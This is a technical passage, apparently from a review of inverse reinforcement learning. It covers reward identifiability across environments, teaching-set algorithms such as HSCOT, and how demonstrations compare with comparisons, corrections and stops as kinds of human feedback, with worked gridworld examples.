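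These are also worst-case results, whereas the teaching dimension is defined for a single task, so the 470,000 samples don't conflict with SCOT's 17 pairs for a grid with the same number of cells. A robot could collect most of the samples in a simulator and would need the teacher only for the relatively few used to learn the expert's policy.

When the expert is noisy, a teacher can still reduce the number of demonstrations needed by choosing where they start. If transitions are deterministic, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis implies that trajectories are more informative when their feature totals vary more. If an expert chooses between two routes and takes one with probability p, the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the routes are equally good and 0.0099 when the expert takes one 99% of the time. The learner would need about 25 times as many trajectories in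 the second case to learn the trade-off equally well.

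## What demonstrations in one environment cannot reveal

So far, the aim of teaching has been for the learner to act well in the environment where it saw the demonstrations. Any reward in the equivalence class is enough for that, apart from ties. But people often infer a reward to use it in another environment, where two rewards from the same class can lead to different behaviour.

### A correct policy with the wrong reward

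In the six-cell grid, demonstrating "down" from the top-right cell teaches the whole equivalence class. With the white weight fixed at −1, the class contains every grey weight below about −2.54. If the teacher's grey weight is −4 and the learner settles on −100, the learner's policy loss in this grid is zero.

If a wall replaces the bottom-middle cell, the only way out of the top-right cell is through grey. The teacher would take that route, for a return of −5.41. Under the learner's weights, the route returns −91.8 and bumping into the outer wall forever returns only −10, so the learner never leaves. Under the teacher's weights, the learner's return is 4.59 lower than the teacher's.

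A learner whose grey weight is too mild fails in a different layout. If the grid gains a row and its centre is blocked, the detour becomes two steps longer. The choice is now between five white cells and one grey cell, and the detour is better if the grey weight is below −(1 + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵), or −3.79. The teacher still takes the detour, but a learner with a grey weight of −3 crosses the grey cell and loses 0.19.

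| Layout | Grey weights that give the teacher's policy |
|---|---|
| Original grid | below −2.54 |
| Bottom-middle cell blocked | −9.10 to −0.10 |
| Longer detour | below −3.79 |

Only weights between −9.10 and −3.79 work in all three layouts. They make up about 40% of the original class, measured by angle. Two state-action pairs are enough to teach this range: "down" from the top-right cell with the longer detour, and "left" from the top-right cell with the bottom row blocked. Neither pair comes from the original grid, and together they make its best demonstration redundant.

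A learner that has seen only the original grid has to guess the grey weight. The centre of the class, about −5.3, happens to work in all three layouts. But if the teacher's weight were −3, which gives the same policy in the original grid, the centre would be wrong for the longer detour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* develops methods for this situation that aim for the lowest expected loss given a prior over rewards. The result depends on the prior, and the most popular prior is biased, according to the paper.

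### Which ambiguity no experiment removes

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask how much a learner could find out by watching the same agent in many environments. They give each state its own reward and consider tasks that never end.

Some ambiguity remains whatever the learner does, because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes what the agent does in any environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and compare it to a choice of units. (The six-cell grid, which has an exit, fits their setting if the agent goes from the exit to a resting state with a reward of 0, and the constant is added to that reward too.) A constant reward is also consistent with any behaviour, so Amin and Singh require the learner to succeed only if the true reward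 is not constant.

To remove the choice of units, they rescale every reward so that the worst state has 0 and the best has 1. For example, rewards of −4 for grey, −1 for white and 0 for resting become 0, 0.75 and 1. They then prove that if two rewards still differ after rescaling, they lead to different behaviour in at least one environment. The right experiment can therefore remove all the remaining ambiguity, which they call experimental.

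In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a cell x. Demonstrations in this maze cannot show whether x is the only rewarding cell or another cell, y, has a smaller reward. If new walls put x 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent goes to y, then y must have a reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, that reward must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward at x, ignoring any rewards on the way.

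If the learner can build any environment it likes on the same states, it can find every reward in three steps:

1. Put the states in pairs and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two is at least as good. Pair up the winners and repeat until only the best state is left, then find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying forever and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and otherwise to the worst, where it then remains. If the agent stays, the state's rescaled reward is at least p. If it gambles, the reward is at most p.
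3. Adjust p separately for each state so as to halve the range of possible rewards, and repeat.

The learner can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, it needs 7 experiments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 6 to narrow down the rest, or 20 in all.

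These are 20 environments, not 20 demonstrations. The learner sees the agent's whole policy in each and uses about 790 state-action pairs in total.

A teacher who knows the reward could teach it with two environments. In one, each gamble would be slightly worse than staying, and in the other slightly better, so the agent's choices would pin down every reward. A threshold can be taught the same way, with one example on each side. Brown and colleagues prove a similar result for testing. Someone who knows the reward can observe a rational agent's policy in two specially built environments and tell whether it will act nearly optimally in every environment with the same states.

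Because real experimenters can rarely build arbitrary environments, Amin and Singh also consider a learner that has to choose from a fixed collection. Their greedy algorithm picks the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of rewards, whichever policy the agent follows. The volume it rules out with about 4.6n environments falls short of what the best strategy rules out with n by at most 1% of the starting volume.

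They tested it on 10-by-10 mazes that the learner could change only by placing walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. With γ = 0.8, an agent stays at a cell worth 1 only if the cell worth 10 is at least 12 steps away, and walls can create that distance. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell was 0.27 with greedy selection and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. With a single maze, the best of many attempts had an error above 5.

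### When the learner cannot choose its tasks

A household robot has to take tasks as they come. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model an agent that does one task after another for the same person. The reward in each task has two parts. One is specific to the task and known to the agent, such as a bonus for parking the car. The other stays the same across tasks, such as courtesy towards other drivers, and the agent has to infer it. Each round goes as follows:

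1. A task arrives, with its own environment and its own known reward.
2. The agent proposes a policy.
3. If the policy's return is more than ε below the best possible, this counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates an optimal policy. Otherwise the person shows nothing.

The number of demonstrations is therefore the number of mistakes. Amin and colleagues prove that with d unknown weights it is at most

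2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε),

however many tasks arrive and whoever chooses them. For eight features and ε = 0.1, on a scale where the unknown part of the return lies between −1 and 1, the limit is about 680.

Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the weights still possible, and the agent acts on the weights at its centre. When the agent makes a mistake, the person's policy is better than the agent's under the true weights but no better under the central ones. This rules out half of the ellipsoid. The algorithm encloses the other half in a new ellipsoid, which for eight features is at least 5% smaller. But no mistake rules out weights within ε/2 of the true ones, so the ellipsoid cannot shrink forever and the mistakes must stop.

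Amin and colleagues also prove that the worst-case number of mistakes grows at least as fast as d × log(1/ε), because an adversary can test one feature at a time and set the task's own reward so that the agent has about an even chance of being wrong.

If the person demonstrates single trajectories instead of whole policies, the limit rises to the order of d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The person has to start the demonstration from the state where the agent went wrong, since a trajectory from the usual start might never reach that state.

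None of this guarantees that the agent finds the right reward. If an adversary repeats one task forever, the agent learns what to do from the first demonstration and makes no further mistakes, however wrong its reward is. A learner with a grey weight of −100 could cross the six-cell grid a million times without a mistake, then stop the first time someone blocks the bottom row. Its earlier success is little evidence that its reward is right, because those tasks never tested the reward.

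A partial converse holds. If no possible task could make the agent err again, all its weights must be within ε of the true ones. But an agent that does not choose its tasks cannot reach that point.

Choosing only the known part of the reward may not be enough either. If the environment is fixed and v·μ is the same under every policy for some direction v, the person's behaviour can never reveal the part of the reward along v.

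### The single-environment theorem

Larian and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about two environments with the same features and the same true weights w. Each environment has a set of directions, formed by scaling and adding the differences in feature counts between pairs of possible trajectories. If environment 2 has a direction that environment 1 lacks, then some reward other than w fits all the feedback anyone could give in environment 1 but contradicts some feedback from environment 2.

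The proof constructs such a reward:

1. Take a direction that exists only in environment 2 and remove the part of it that environment 1 can produce. What is left, u, is at right angles to every feature difference in environment 1.
2. Add a multiple of u to w. This changes no comparison between trajectories in environment 1, since the dot product of u with each difference is zero.
3. Find two trajectories in environment 2 whose difference is not at right angles to u.
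4. Choose the sign and size of the multiple so that the new reward ranks these two trajectories the wrong way round.

For example, let environment 1 be the six-cell grid and environment 2 be the same grid with a dead-end red cell added below the bottom-right corner. The teacher's weight on red is −10. Environment 1 has no red cells, so u points along the red axis, and a learner taught there could give red any weight.

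The theorem shows only that the learner ranks two trajectories wrongly, which may do no harm. Suppose the learner gives red a weight of −2. From the bottom-right cell, an agent that visits red once on its way out has a true return of −12.79, and one that first bumps into the wall five times has a true return of −6.13. The learner estimates the first return at −5.59, so it wrongly prefers that trajectory. But both trajectories are worse than the best route, which goes straight out with a return of −3.44, and the learner still takes that route.

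A larger change to the reward usually does change the best policy in environment 2. Since u is invisible in environment 1, the learner could add or subtract any amount of it and still fit that environment. If it adds enough, the best policy in environment 2 has the highest possible count along u, and if it subtracts enough, the lowest. The teacher's policy cannot have both the highest and the lowest count unless every policy has the same count. So if two policies that start from the same state in environment 2 have different counts along u, some reward that fits environment 1 perfectly gives the wrong policy in environment 2. In the example, a learner that gives red a weight of +5 would move into the red cell and stay, for a true return of −91.

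In the harmless case, the agent's choices do not affect u. For instance, the agent might sometimes start on a red cell that it must leave at once and cannot re-enter.

The theorem also does not cover some failures. The six-cell grid already has feature differences in every direction of the two-dimensional space of weights, so the theorem does not apply to the blocked bottom row or the longer detour. The learner fails in those two cases because demonstrations give only inequalities, which a range of grey weights can satisfy.

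### A test for whether a reward will transfer

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when rewards inferred from demonstrations give the best policy in a new environment. Like Cao and colleagues, they assume maximum-entropy experts whose exact action probabilities the learner knows. Suppose the learner has observed experts in two environments. Every reward that fits both experts gives the best policy in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would not narrow down the reward further. One can check this condition before collecting any demonstrations, because the test compares the ranks of two matrices built from the transition probabilities and discount factors.

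This condition can hold even when the reward is impossible to identify. In one of their experiments, the agent moves on a grid while the wind pushes it about, and nothing it does affects the wind. An extra reward for every moment of north wind would change no decision, so no number of experts can rule it out. But after experts in four environments with different wind patterns, every reward that fitted also gave the best policy under new patterns. (Amin and Singh's learner could identify even this part of the reward, but only by building a world in which the agent controls the wind.)

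### Two hundred small layouts

Larian and colleagues checked how much the layout matters by sampling 200 grids of two rows and three columns, 40 for each number of grey cells from one to five. Each grid had an exit in a random position. For each grid, they computed the equivalence class from all the optimal demonstrations. Some classes were thin wedges. Others were much larger, and these typically came from grids with more grey cells.

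The paper presents this as evidence that the ambiguity in its theorem is typical. The evidence does show that how much a demonstration can reveal depends on the layout. But a wedge narrower than a half-plane needs constraints in two different directions, and these already span the plane, so two such layouts do not meet the theorem's condition. They are more like the six-cell grid and its variants, where the classes differ although no direction is missing.

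The sample is also less varied than it sounds. Only 6 × 6 = 36 layouts have one grey cell, and another 36 have five, so each of those groups of 40 must contain repeats. There are 372 layouts in total, few enough to check them all.

### Choosing environments, then demonstrations

HSCOT, the successor to SCOT, works in three steps:

1. List every distinct constraint that feedback in any of the training environments could supply.
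2. Pick the environment that can supply the most constraints not yet covered, and repeat until the chosen environments can supply them all.
3. Within those environments, pick the piece of feedback that supplies the most uncovered constraints, and repeat until every constraint is covered.

HSCOT first minimizes the number of environments and only then the number of pieces of feedback, which can lead to extra demonstrations. If one environment supplies 10 constraints through 10 separate demonstrations, and two others supply five each through a single demonstration, HSCOT picks the first environment and gives 10 demonstrations instead of two. That makes sense if setting up an environment takes a lot of work, as it might with a physical robot, but not if the environments are levels in a simulator.

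Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT in two domains, each with 50 environments that shared a reward. GridWorld used 6-by-6 grids. LavaMiniGrid had mazes with lava, and its four features were the distance to the goal, standing on lava, being next to lava, and a small penalty per step. In each domain, they taught the learner in 40 environments and measured its policy loss in the 10 it had never seen. They repeated everything with 10 random seeds. The baseline, uniform teaching, gave the same amount of feedback but chose it at random across environments.

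In GridWorld, HSCOT's learners had zero loss in the held-out environments with demonstrations and each of the three other kinds of feedback tested, while uniform teaching left substantial losses. In LavaMiniGrid, HSCOT's losses were close to zero. With demonstrations, HSCOT used an average of 4.3 environments in GridWorld and 5.5 in LavaMiniGrid, while uniform teaching used 5.2 and 7.1.

The difference in the number of environments is small and partly due to how the baseline works. A teacher that draws demonstrations at random from 40 environments will rarely draw two from the same one, so it would need only five or six demonstrations to use 5.2 environments on average. More importantly, a similar number of well-chosen demonstrations taught a reward that worked in every held-out GridWorld environment.

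Larian and colleagues report that a small number of environments could cover every constraint from 40 environments, which is surprising because different layouts usually give different constraints. The experiments may have removed redundant constraints as well as duplicates. If so, HSCOT's teaching sets are less wasteful than its description implies.

Random selection is also a weak baseline. The experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from choosing environments and how much from choosing demonstrations within them. Running SCOT in randomly chosen environments would have separated the two. The domains are small, the simulated teacher never makes a mistake, and the held-out environments come from the same generator as the training ones. A layout with an unfamiliar kind of terrain would bring back the problem of the red cell.

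### When the learner picks the environment

HSCOT needs a teacher who knows the reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose instead, from a fixed set of environments and with a noisy expert. The learner first cycles through the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it asks for a demonstration in whichever environment would add the most information relative to what it already has. (*CRED* (2026) also designs environments for a learner, but then asks a person to choose between pairs of trajectories.)

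They compared this with cycling through the environments throughout, which is a stronger baseline than random feedback. In a set of 100 random mazes, a learner that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 trajectories as the cycling learner after 100. The learner that skipped the first phase often asked for mazes in which every goal was walled off. An expert that can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the other cells are all worth the same.

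In another test, each learner saw 100 trajectories from a set of 10 environments and then acted in 1,000 new ones. The table gives the largest loss in any of the new environments.

| How the learner got its demonstrations | Every environment about equally different from the others | Some environments similar, others isolated |
|---|---|---|
| All from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Cycling through all 10 | 0.032 | 0.196 |
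| Choosing each time, without the first phase | 0.029 | 0.126 |

When the environments were all about equally different from one another, nearly all of the improvement came from using more than one. Choosing among them mattered much more when some were near-duplicates, because cycling through them all then wastes demonstrations on environments that add little new information. When all 10 gave the same information about the reward, choosing made no difference.

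Villin and colleagues also prove a two-part limit on the loss in a new environment. The first part shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second depends on how much the best policy in the new environment is affected by directions of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations from the same environments do not reduce this second part, so a learner that had never seen red would need an environment with a red cell.

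## Demonstrations compared with other kinds of human feedback

A person who cannot demonstrate a task well may still be able to judge it, and some tasks take far fewer judgments than demonstrations to teach. The polygon tower with states up to 44 takes 22 demonstrated state-action pairs to teach. But if all the wrong actions are equally bad, so that the teacher's weights are (0, 0, 1), three comparisons between actions are enough. In state 3, the teacher says that actions 1 and 2 are equally good, and that actions 2 and 3 are equally good. Only w₁ = w₂ = 0 fits both answers. The teacher then says that the last action is better than action 1, which makes w₃ positive and the last action the best in every state.

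In the six-cell grid, a demonstration can be more informative than a comparison. One state-action pair, "down" from the top-right cell, supplies both binding constraints, whereas a comparison supplies only one.

### Feedback as constraints

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for a trajectory. If Φ(ξ) is the discounted total of each feature along the trajectory ξ, the person chooses ξ with a probability proportional to exp(β w·Φ(ξ)). A person who makes no errors (the limit as β goes to infinity) always chooses the best option, so the learner can infer that

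w·(Φ(chosen) − Φ(other)) ≥ 0 for every other option.

The kinds of feedback differ in what the other options are. Larian and colleagues study four:

| Feedback | Other options | Example from the top-right cell | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: the person acts | Every other action in each state visited | "Down" | −w₀ ≥ 0 and 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 |
| Comparison: the person picks the better of two trajectories | The other trajectory | The detour is better than crossing grey | 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 |
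| Correction: the person improves the agent's trajectory | The agent's trajectory | The agent bumps into the wall before the detour, and the person removes the bump | −w₀ ≥ 0 |
| Emergency stop: the person freezes the agent where it is | Letting the agent go on | The agent is about to enter grey and stay there | w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 |

Jeon and colleagues call this kind of correction an "improvement" and use "correction" for a push on a robot arm. The person chooses that push from all possible pushes, and it supplies many constraints, as a demonstration does.

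When a person stops an agent, the learner can infer only that continuing would have been worse than standing still forever. If the weights are −1 for white and −4 for grey, a person who makes no errors would not stop an agent that was merely crossing the grey cell, because crossing returns −5.41 and standing still returns −10. The learner can also draw an inference when nobody stops the agent from crossing: if white is −1, grey is no worse than −9.10.

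The timing of an intervention can supply further constraints. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) compares the corrected behaviour with the behaviour it replaced, and also compares stretches of the robot's behaviour leading up to the intervention. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the person can correct the robot by moving things in the scene instead of moving the robot.

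### Twenty queries of each kind

Larian and colleagues tested how quickly each kind of feedback narrows down the weights in one grid with two features. They drew 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 random queries of a single kind, repeated each setting 100 times, and measured the share of weights that remained possible. Each demonstration was a whole trajectory.

Demonstrations left the smallest consistent region at every budget, and most of the reduction came from the first one. Comparisons left a much larger region at first but came close to demonstrations from about 15 queries. Corrections and stops levelled off at much larger regions, with stops the largest. The paper's measurements show no crossover between comparisons and demonstrations up to 20 queries, although its text describes comparisons as overtaking demonstrations as the budget grows.

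In the six-cell grid, a single comparison always leaves 180° of the 360° of possible directions, while one trajectory from a random cell other than the exit leaves 75° on average. If the boundaries of random comparisons fell at uniformly random angles, n comparisons would leave 360°/(n + 1) on average, so it would take 16 to get below the 21.5° that the best demonstration leaves.

Demonstrations have such a large early advantage because the learner compares each demonstrated action with every alternative, including ones it has never seen anyone take. This requires knowing the transition rules. A learner comparing two recorded trajectories adds up the features in each, so it doesn't need the transition rules until it plans. Jeon and colleagues note that comparing trajectories also makes the person's options explicit, whereas with a demonstration the learner has to assume what the options were.

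The experiment used random queries, so it does not show how a teacher who chooses the queries would fare. In the six-cell grid, two chosen comparisons beat any number of demonstrations. Both involve an agent that starts in the top-right cell and either crosses grey at once or wastes some steps against the wall before taking the detour:

- Wasting two steps is better than crossing (−5.22 against −5.41), so grey is at most −3.79.
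- Crossing is better than wasting three steps (−5.41 against −5.70), so grey is at least −4.32.

These limits assume that white is −1, but the two answers also imply that white is negative. The answers leave a 1.8° wedge of rewards, and every reward in it also gives the right policy in the blocked grid and the grid with the longer detour.

With k features, exact teaching takes at least k comparisons, unless some change in the weights makes no difference to the policy. With fewer than k, there is always some direction in which the learner can change the weights by any amount without contradicting an answer. The polygon tower, with three features and three answers, reaches this minimum. The diamond game has 24 features and needs at least 24 comparisons, so comparisons are not a quick way to teach it.

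Random comparisons can also reveal little about the most important parts of the reward. In Larian and colleagues' lava mazes, random stops taught the learner more than random comparisons did. Stops tended to come just before the agent entered lava, which carried the largest penalty, while two random trajectories seldom differed in their contact with lava. When HSCOT chose the feedback, stops required the most mazes, 12.0 on average, compared with 7.5 for comparisons, 6.9 for corrections and 5.5 for demonstrations.

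### Unlimited feedback

Larian and colleagues also ask what each kind of feedback could reveal if there were no limit on its amount. With unlimited comparisons, the learner keeps the weights that satisfy

w·(Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′)) ≥ 0 whenever the teacher strictly prefers ξ to ξ′.

With unlimited demonstrations, the demonstration region contains the reward functions under which every optimal trajectory is at least as good as any other from the same start. Their first proposition states that the comparison region lies strictly inside this region. They argue that comparisons can rank optimal trajectories above the rest, as demonstrations do, but can also rank two suboptimal trajectories against each other, which demonstrations never do. The two comparisons above both rank suboptimal trajectories, since the best route neither crosses grey nor wastes a step.

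Two more propositions make the same claim about corrections and stops. Corrections can rank suboptimal trajectories too, but only ones with the same start. A stop compares a trajectory with a frozen version of itself, so it reveals nothing about features that the trajectory never meets. In the paper's example grid, unlimited comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. (The formulas for corrections and stops omit the condition that the teacher prefers the chosen option. Taken literally, the one for corrections would make all trajectories from the same start equally good.)

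The first proposition fails when optimal trajectories tie. Suppose an agent makes one choice between a red, a blue and a grey exit, worth 1, 1 and 0. A teacher who demonstrates both red and blue shows that their weights are equal. Strict comparisons put red and blue above grey but leave out the tied pair, so weights of 2, 1 and 0 fit every comparison. Those weights are in the comparison region but not in the demonstration region. The demonstration region is also flat, so its volume is smaller, the opposite of what the proposition states.

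A learner with weights of 2, 1 and 0 loses nothing in this task, because it picks red. In a larger environment it might walk past a blue exit to reach a red one. Larian and colleagues do assume that comparisons supply some ranking that demonstrations do not, but the proof also needs the converse, that demonstrations supply nothing that comparisons lack. Ruling out ties between optimal trajectories would repair it. So would letting people answer "equally good", as Skalse and colleagues do in their model of errorless comparisons. (In the six-cell grid the problem does not arise, because an agent can waste time in so many ways that some routes are only just better or worse than a tied pair.)

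Random transitions create a separate problem for comparisons. Suppose one action leads to a cell worth m, and another leads to a cell worth 1 or a cell worth 0 with equal probability. Comparing the outcomes can show that m is between 0 and 1, but not whether it is above one half, which the agent needs to know. A single demonstration provides this information. Skalse and colleagues point out that errorless comparisons reveal only the order of trajectories, which is not enough to find an optimal policy when transitions are random. The proposition therefore also requires deterministic transitions, or people who compare gambles as well as outcomes.

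Errors in people's choices can help a learner infer how much better one trajectory is than another. If people choose as in Jeon and colleagues' model with β = 1, they pick the better trajectory 73% of the time when it is better by 1, and 88% of the time when it is better by 2. A learner that sees the same question answered many times can therefore infer the size of the difference, as it can from a maximum-entropy teacher's choices. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data.

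### When people make mistakes

With realistic amounts of data, the most informative kind of feedback can depend on how often people make errors. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people with different values of β. Demonstrations were the most informative feedback when people made few errors, but comparisons were more informative when they made many, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback. A careless demonstrator chooses among all possible trajectories, many of which reveal little. A comparison limits the person to two options, and the learner can pick two that differ in a useful way.

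Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, using slippery controls that made demonstrating hard. The participants answered comparisons almost perfectly. A learner chose its own queries much better when it estimated β separately for each kind of feedback than when it used a default value. If the estimate is uncertain, it is safer to underestimate people's reliability, because a learner that overestimates it becomes confident in their mistakes.

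Comparisons are not always reliable. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a study with five volunteers in which, for one kind of comparison, most people preferred the behaviour with the lower return, because behaviour that scores well can still look clumsy. A learner that treats every answer as certain would rule out the true reward after one such answer.

### What a query costs the person

Counting queries favours demonstrations if a demonstration takes more effort than a comparison. In the budget experiment, the first demonstration helped roughly as much as 15 random comparisons, so a comparison would have to take about a fifteenth of the effort to be equally efficient.

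*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) let a simulated robot weigh information against cost. It used illustrative rather than measured costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no judgement. The algorithm divides the information by the logarithm of the cost, which weakens the effect of cost. A demonstration has twice the cost of a comparison but has to be only 1.3 times as informative for the robot to choose it.

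When Fitzgerald and colleagues ignored costs, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. When they included costs, it asked for more yes-or-no judgements. Jeon and colleagues likewise found that demonstrations were best early and comparisons later. This fits the geometry, since demonstrations quickly narrow the weights to the equivalence class but cannot narrow them further. Ghosal and colleagues nevertheless advise against always starting with demonstrations, because people may be bad at giving them.

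Some direct evidence on effort comes from Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026). *Asking Smarter Questions* had 12 people answer comparisons about a simulated robot arm carrying coffee, and compared their workload ratings with those of 12 other people who had physically guided a robot arm in the team's earlier study, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. But the ratings covered whole sessions, with ten comparisons or three demonstrations per task, so the gap per query is probably wider.

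Merker and colleagues also come closest to testing whether comparisons can convey what people fail to show. Someone guiding a robot may keep a cup upright but forget how close it gets to a person. Their learner detects which features the demonstrations neglected, discards what it had inferred about those features, and uses comparison questions to learn about them instead. In simulation, after five questions, it did 13% better on average than a learner that kept its original inferences. In the user study, both this method and telling people which feature to attend to improved the learned reward.

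Directing attention has a drawback. When one feature was missing and simulated people judged only that feature, the learner improved at first and then got worse. The simulated people's answers showed which way the feature mattered but not how much relative to the others.

### Larger tasks and language models

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained neural-network reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and driving. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across these environments. Descriptions, which assign a value to a group of similar states and actions, generally did best. Averaging the models for all six kinds worked as well as the best single kind in one environment but gave little or no benefit in another.

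These results provide little evidence about efficiency per query, because every kind of feedback had a dataset of about 10,000 items. Metz and colleagues also turned each demonstration into a preference for that demonstration over a random trajectory. This gives up the main advantage of demonstrations, that the learner can compare each one with many alternatives.

None of these studies applies its results to reward models trained on human comparisons of a language model's answers. Metz and colleagues leave language models to future work, and Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback as an open problem. The constraint argument would apply directly only if the reward were a weighted sum of fixed, known features and people's errors followed a known pattern. A neural reward model usually learns its features from the same comparisons, so it can fit a comparison by changing the features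 instead of ruling out weights.

The comparisons would also have to be varied enough. People usually compare two answers to the same prompt, so their feedback is more like Larian and colleagues' corrections than like comparisons between any two trajectories. This may matter little if the reward model only has to choose between answers to one prompt, since rankings across prompts are then irrelevant. Rare faults are a bigger worry, because if a serious fault seldom appears in just one of the two answers, the comparisons leave its weight almost unconstrained, as random comparisons did with the weight on lava.
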